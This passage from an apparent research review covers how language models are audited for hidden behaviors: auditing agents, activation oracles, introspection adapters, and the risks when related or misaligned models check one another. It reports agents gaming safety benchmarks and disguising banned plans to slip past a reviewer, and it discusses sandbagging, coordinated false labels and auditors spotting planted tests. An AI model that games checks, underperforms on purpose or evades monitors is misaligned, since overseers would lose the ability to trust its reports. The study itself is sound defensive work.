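Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted behaviors are easier for such tools because narrow training leaves concepts unrelated to the conversation in the model's activations. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. In the `randomNum` example, the cause was in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know how it affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues also cite *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) as evidence that results on implanted behaviors can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model.

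This is a good explanation, but the two kinds of test also set different tasks. The agent in an auditing game has to discover an unknown behavior, whereas the predictor in the CHIVE test already knows the behavior and has a possible cause to consider, so a tool that suggests where to look helps less. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this makes much difference. In four cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior, they described only the behavior to two older Claude models. Each model named that cause within three guesses at least 60 percent of the time.

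Their test also excludes tools that intervene on the model, because intervening would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. It covers only behaviors that a change to the prompt can explain. Interpretability tools might be more useful for questions that changing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model has recognized that it is being tested without saying so, but it is hard to check whether the tools are right in those cases.

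It is unclear which benchmark best represents the problems a developer would face. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful tendency that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse than one researchers add afterwards. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of target because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

### Whether many runs add up to full coverage

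If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A single run of Anthropic's July 2025 investigator succeeded with probability $p=0.13$, and combining many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. That is well below what many independent runs would achieve if the agent combining their findings always recognized a correct answer, since four such runs would have been enough to reach 42 percent.

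Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate suggests. If the default agent had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success on every run, whatever the target, 16 runs would almost certainly include a success. But its average would also be 35.5 percent if it always succeeded on 35.5 percent of targets and always failed on the rest, and then 16 runs on each target would still succeed on only 35.5 percent of them.

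The default agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so a second run would rarely be needed. It found the skepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained target with supervised concealment training. At that rate, another 16 runs would have a 64 percent chance of finding it at least once. If the agent never mentions Anthropic, repeating the audit will not reveal that the target praises Anthropic's researchers.

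Changing the tool can therefore help more than repeating the same search. One hidden behavior is agreeing with users who are wrong. The default agent found it in 17 of 64 runs, and the agent with Petri summaries found it in 41. For animal welfare, the Petri agent did worse, with 37 successes in 64. If runs are independent and each agent's success rate is the same on every version of a target, two runs compare as follows:

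| Two runs | Agreeing with wrong users | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Default agent twice | 46% | 99.6% |
| Default agent once, Petri agent once | 74% | 97% |

The mixed pair does only slightly worse on the easy behavior and much better on the harder one, even though the Petri agent has the lower average score.

A more unusual method looks for a behavior without needing the situation that triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a model learns a behavior more easily if it already has it in some hidden form. They briefly train the model on blatant examples of the behavior, updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters. If the model learns the behavior much faster than a comparison model does, or much faster than it learns other behaviors, it may have had the behavior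 before this training.

Kane and colleagues first tested this method on five models that misbehave only when the system prompt tells them nobody will review their answers. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish these models from harmless versions, but brief training on 5 percent of the parameters did. The method also distinguished seven of the smaller *AuditBench* models from the model they came from.

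In a test on natural behavior, Kane and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B on examples of claiming to have run code that it hadn't run. Other researchers had found prompts that make the model do this through a large search. Training 5 percent of the available parameters produced 64 percent of the effect of training them all. Training 5 percent produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

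With this method, auditors don't have to guess the trigger, but they still have to guess the behavior and write examples of it. They can therefore check only for dangers they already know about. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a hidden problem, and an audit finds half of such problems and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden problem becomes

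$$\frac{0.10\times 0.50}{0.10\times 0.50+0.90}\approx 5.3\%$$

The audit has roughly halved the risk. To reduce it to 1 percent, the audit would have to find about 91 percent of such problems.

The detection rate depends on how the problem got into the model, which a developer usually won't know. If the problem resembles those in document-trained targets with supervised concealment training, an agent using scaffolded text completion might find it 86.6 percent of the time, and a clean audit would lower the risk that the model has the problem from 10 to 1.5 percent. If it resembles those in demonstration-trained targets with KTO, detection might be closer to 22.2 percent, and the same result would lower the risk only to 8 percent.

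More audits lower the risk only if they can find what earlier ones missed. Three independent audits, each with a 50 percent chance of detecting a problem, would lower it to 1.4 percent if none found anything. But an audit also has a 50 percent detection rate if it always finds half of the possible problems and never finds the other half. In that case, the first clean audit lowers the risk to 5.3 percent, and repeating the audit doesn't lower it further.

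## When a model helps to audit itself

Repeating an audit adds little if every auditor misses the same problems, and an auditor closely related to the target model is likely to share its weaknesses. The relationship can take four forms, each with its own main risk:

- One language model writes the labels and also scores them, so the scorer may repeat the explainer's mistakes.
- The auditor comes from the target's family or learned from the same data, so it may treat the target's faults as normal.
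- Researchers train the target's own weights to report on the target, and the reports may reflect that training instead of what the model computes.
- The model doing the oversight is itself misaligned and misreports on purpose.

### The same model labels and scores

When one model is both explainer and scorer, a label can score well because the model associates it with the same kind of text in both roles. Suppose a feature responds to polite refusals and the explainer labels it "hedged tone". A second copy of the same model may also associate that phrase with refusals and sort the test passages correctly. The label would then score well but could mislead a human reviewer, who might think of weather forecasts instead.

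The scorer may also give higher scores to labels worded the way it would word them. Researchers can measure this by having models from several families score the same labels and checking whether each model rates the labels it wrote higher than the other models do.

Barez and colleagues point out that a single explainer can also repeat the same systematic error in every label it writes, whereas human investigators work somewhat independently. If developers then use those labels to improve the model that writes the next set, the error may grow while the scores continue to rise.

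In natural-language autoencoders, the writer and the checker both start as copies of the target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy to describe an activation $h$ in words and another to rebuild the activation from the words alone. Their score is the share of variation that the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ recovers:

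$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The two copies first learned from summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

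This score doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle learn a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the text readable by starting from summaries and penalizing drift, but the descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens.

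### Auditors from the same family

An auditor from the same model family as the target was probably trained on much of the same data. If that training led both models to treat flattery as polite, the auditor may fail to flag a flattering answer.

Copies of one model also tend to search in the same places. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for ways to train bad behavior out of other models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95 percent used preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another. The agents shared a literature survey and could read one another's results, which explains some of this agreement, but a developer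 that runs five copies of one model as auditors still should not count their reports as five independent opinions.

Training data can make models alike in ways nobody intended. Anthropic reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that language models can transmit behavioral traits through hidden signals in the data they generate. A model could become misaligned by training on reasoning that looked aligned but was written by a misaligned model. An auditor trained on text from the target or its predecessor might therefore inherit a problem that no one could find by reading the text.

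### Activation oracles

A close relationship between auditor and target can also help. Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a model can access information about itself that is hard to recover from outside. Researchers try to use this access by training a copy of the target, or of the model the target came from, to answer questions about activations. This copy is called an activation oracle.

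Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Activation Oracles*. An investigator runs the target on some text, takes activations from one layer, and writes a question for the oracle, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. The question comes with placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

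$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It learned to do this from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and tasks that required predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. Training took 90 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B, much less compute than training dictionaries for every layer.

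The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but the main tests used targets fine-tuned to keep a secret or give bad advice. In one test, the target gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. In another, the target follows hidden instructions that arrive in base64, and the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. The best oracles matched or beat the earlier white-box tools on all four auditing tasks, and matched or beat the best method of any kind on three.

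These results do not establish that an oracle reads anything beyond the target's input, because it can reconstruct that text and answer from it. Researchers call this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on one group of tasks, a model given only the input text did at least as well as tools that read activations.

To test for text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favorite foods. They then gave the oracle the activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for copies without the fine-tuning, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles were therefore reading something that was not in the text, but not very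 well, since the fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80 percent correctly when asked directly.

Oracles also tend to answer whether or not the activations contain the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles confidently made up details when pressed to be specific. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, noticed that oracles for Qwen models often say "No" whatever the question. In a safety review, an investigator who asks whether the target is being deceptive will therefore often get a reassuring but meaningless "No". On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with a score of 0.83, where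 0.5 is guessing.

Bauer and colleagues improved their oracles' training data by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. This change and several smaller ones raised the oracles' average score on the team's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

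### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter changes the target itself so that it describes its own behavior. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started with Llama 3.3 70B and made hundreds of versions with known behaviors. One version downplays fire risks, another always chooses the cheapest home, and another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter $A$, to make every version describe its own behavior:

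$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\right]$$

$M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave version $i$ its behavior, $x$ is a question about unusual habits, and $y$ is the correct description. Only the adapter $A$ changes during this training. Because the same $A$ has to produce a different answer for each version, it can't succeed by memorizing one description. In a later round, a language model graded reports from versions not used in the earlier training, and the adapter learned to favor producing accurate reports over invented ones.

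With the adapter as a tool, the *AuditBench* agent identified the hidden behavior in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. This lead may have disappeared, because scaffolded text completion scored 58 percent after the benchmark's researchers retrained some of the targets. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 targets.

The adapter also exposed an attack that a developer might not notice in the training data. Nine models had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful answers. A program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, one of which was right in 57.8 percent of runs. The reports described the attack's effect, that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher.

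Over 100 questions, a copy of the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective game reported 16 of the 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. The adapter never got the model to report the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models.

Part of what the adapter reports comes from its own training. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a model has none of the behaviors in the training set, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. In one test, it reported sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) in 33.0 percent of responses from two models that did sandbag, and in 15.8 percent from models with other problems. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such report raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10 percent to only 19 percent.

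The choice of training models also affects how much bad behavior the adapter reports. Adding harmless, helpful models to the training set lowered the rate of correct reports on *AuditBench* targets from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. The researchers suspect that this biased the adapter toward reporting good behavior. A developer could therefore make a model's reports more reassuring by changing the training set, without changing the model's behavior.

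Models are less likely to report behaviors they already had before the adapter was trained. When the researchers added a behavior after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22 to 26 percent of responses, compared with 8 to 10 percent when the original model already had it. Many real problems could arise in a model's ordinary training, leaving no clean version to start from. Activation oracles could have the same weakness, since one built from a flawed model might treat the flaw as normal.

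### How to check what a model reports about itself

Barez and colleagues list several ways a self-report can go wrong. The model may make up a plausible explanation, express too much confidence in it, change it when someone rewords the question, or mislead on purpose. They recommend testing each report against independent evidence. If a report attributes an answer to a particular feature, an investigator can remove that feature and see whether the answer changes. The investigator can also rephrase the question, use a different interpretability tool, or check how often the model is right when it expresses confidence.

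Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran checks of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used it to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

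Checking whether a model privately suspects it is being tested is harder, because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measurements changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for transcripts of real use, and less often after the researchers made the inputs more realistic. These results support the measurement in general but can't confirm any single description.

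All these checks start from something the model has reported. An investigator can test a reported backdoor by trying its trigger, but has nothing to try if the model reports none. Barez and colleagues therefore conclude that self-reports can suggest hypotheses and help investigators decide what to examine, but cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective.

### When the checking model may be misaligned

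A misaligned auditor could concentrate its mistakes on dangerous features, whereas an honest auditor's mistakes would fall on harmless and dangerous features alike. If a dictionary has ten million features and 100 of them are dangerous, a misaligned auditor could mislabel only those 100 and still be right about 99.999 percent of the dictionary, so an average accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

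Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce misleading feature labels. In work on other kinds of oversight, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) reported that models of the time could deliberately underperform in machine-learning experiments without simple monitors detecting it. One of the four case studies in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* is about falsified AI-monitoring labels.

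Chen and colleagues measured how often agents cheated when doing safety research. The agents proposed training methods and tried to raise the target model's scores on safety benchmarks. The rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying the behavior of a stronger model. A monitor running on Opus 4.8 had to approve each method's code before it could run. Afterwards, another monitor scanned the full records, including the agents' written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious record.

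This process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In 10 it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in 8 it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Some runs involved more than one of these. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from these 39 runs.

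The true rate may be higher, because Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the final checker. If the monitoring caught only half of the cheating, the true rate would be 4.9 percent. The runs it caught were fairly easy to recognize because the agents wrote down their reasons, with one describing resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not strongly trying to evade detection, so a developer can infer little from the figure about an agent that was.

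In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained checkpoint had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score on Petri audits, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. A misaligned model could use this process to influence its successor. The risk was probably lower here because the best-performing data came from simple templates and public datasets, which leave less room for hidden signals than text Sonnet wrote freely.

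Another limit, according to the researchers, is that some dangers have no benchmark. An automated researcher can only improve what someone has measured, and a rare failure in today's models may become serious in a more capable one before anyone has written a test for it.

### What developers disclose

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it using natural-language autoencoders whose parts had started as copies of Opus 4.6 itself. Anthropic also used the method on Claude Mythos Preview, where the autoencoders' descriptions pointed to reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat such descriptions as leads. They look for repeated themes, give little weight to details, and confirm findings by other means.

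Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, judged the overall risk from misalignment in its deployed models "very low but not fully negligible". The report covers models in use by the summer of 2025, so its judgment doesn't extend to the newer models that now take part in audits.

To judge how independent an audit was, a reader needs to know which model questioned the target, which graded the transcripts, which wrote any labels, and how each is related to the target. "Claude assessed Claude" could mean that an older model read the newer one's transcripts or that a copy of the target explained the target's activations, and these carry different risks.

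### What the safeguards catch

Developers can reduce these risks in several ways, but each safeguard works against only some of the failures.

| Safeguard | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Older or weaker auditor | Leniency that first appears in the new model | Faults inherited from earlier models; subtle sabotage |
| Auditor from another developer | Leniency toward relatives; one family's blind spots | Errors common to most models |
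| Agreement among explainers | Random errors and invented details | Errors that all the explainers share |
| Planted features with known answers | Careless or lenient labeling | Dangers unlike the planted ones; an auditor that recognizes the test |
| Scores that need no language model | False claims about what a feature does | True labels that leave out the danger |
| Human spot checks | High error rates | Rare errors |

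**Older or weaker auditors** should label features nearly as accurately as stronger ones, since small explainer models have scored almost as well as large ones. The difference may be larger in an investigation, where the auditor has to understand what a more capable model is doing. Even frontier monitoring systems have blind spots, and Anthropic built *SLEIGHT-Bench* (2026) from evasive transcripts that exploit them.

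**Auditors from other developers** have been tried at least once, in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models at the same time. An outside assessor has no product to defend, and its models may flag behavior that the target developer's own models would let pass. When Anthropic gave models from four developers more than 300,000 queries that forced a choice between values, each model showed distinct priorities. But models from different developers may have learned from much of the same public text, and the 2026 case studies of sabotage and falsified labels involved models from several developers. White-box work would also require access to the target's activations, which its developer might refuse to give outsiders.

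Agreement between answers is useful even when they all come from one model. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 percent to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of cases passed the filter, so it discarded more than half of the correct answers. In the remaining errors, the oracle had given the same wrong word at least eight times. Explainers from different model families should share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model, although Kim and colleagues warn that their agreement can still reflect a common bias.

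A developer can test an auditor with **planted features**. Barez and colleagues suggest building features with activation patterns designed to fool the labeling process, then checking whether it mislabels them. The number of planted features limits what the developer can conclude. If a test plants 30 features and the auditor catches them all, it could still miss up to about 10 percent of similar features, at the 95 percent confidence level. A misaligned auditor might also recognize the planted features and label only those honestly.

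Some scores need no language model because they come from measurements, such as how strongly a feature activates on a test sentence or how much the output changes when the feature is removed. A lenient scorer can't inflate these scores. But a language model often writes the test sentences, so it can still influence the result by leaving out revealing ones. The reconstruction score for natural-language autoencoders resembles these measurements but does need a language model, because a copy of the target has to read the description.

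Human spot checks avoid the problem of related models. Barez and colleagues propose that experts review a random sample of labels, perhaps 5 percent, without knowing which ones an automatic check has flagged. For ten million features, that is 500,000 labels, or about four years of work for one person at a minute each. If 20 dangerous features have harmless labels, the sample would include one of them on average and would have a 36 percent chance of including none.

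A much smaller sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate: checking 1,000 random labels takes about 17 hours and gives the rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. To find individual dangerous features, people should spend most of their remaining time on features where the other safeguards give conflicting results, for example where an outside model's label differs from the label given by a model in the target's own family.
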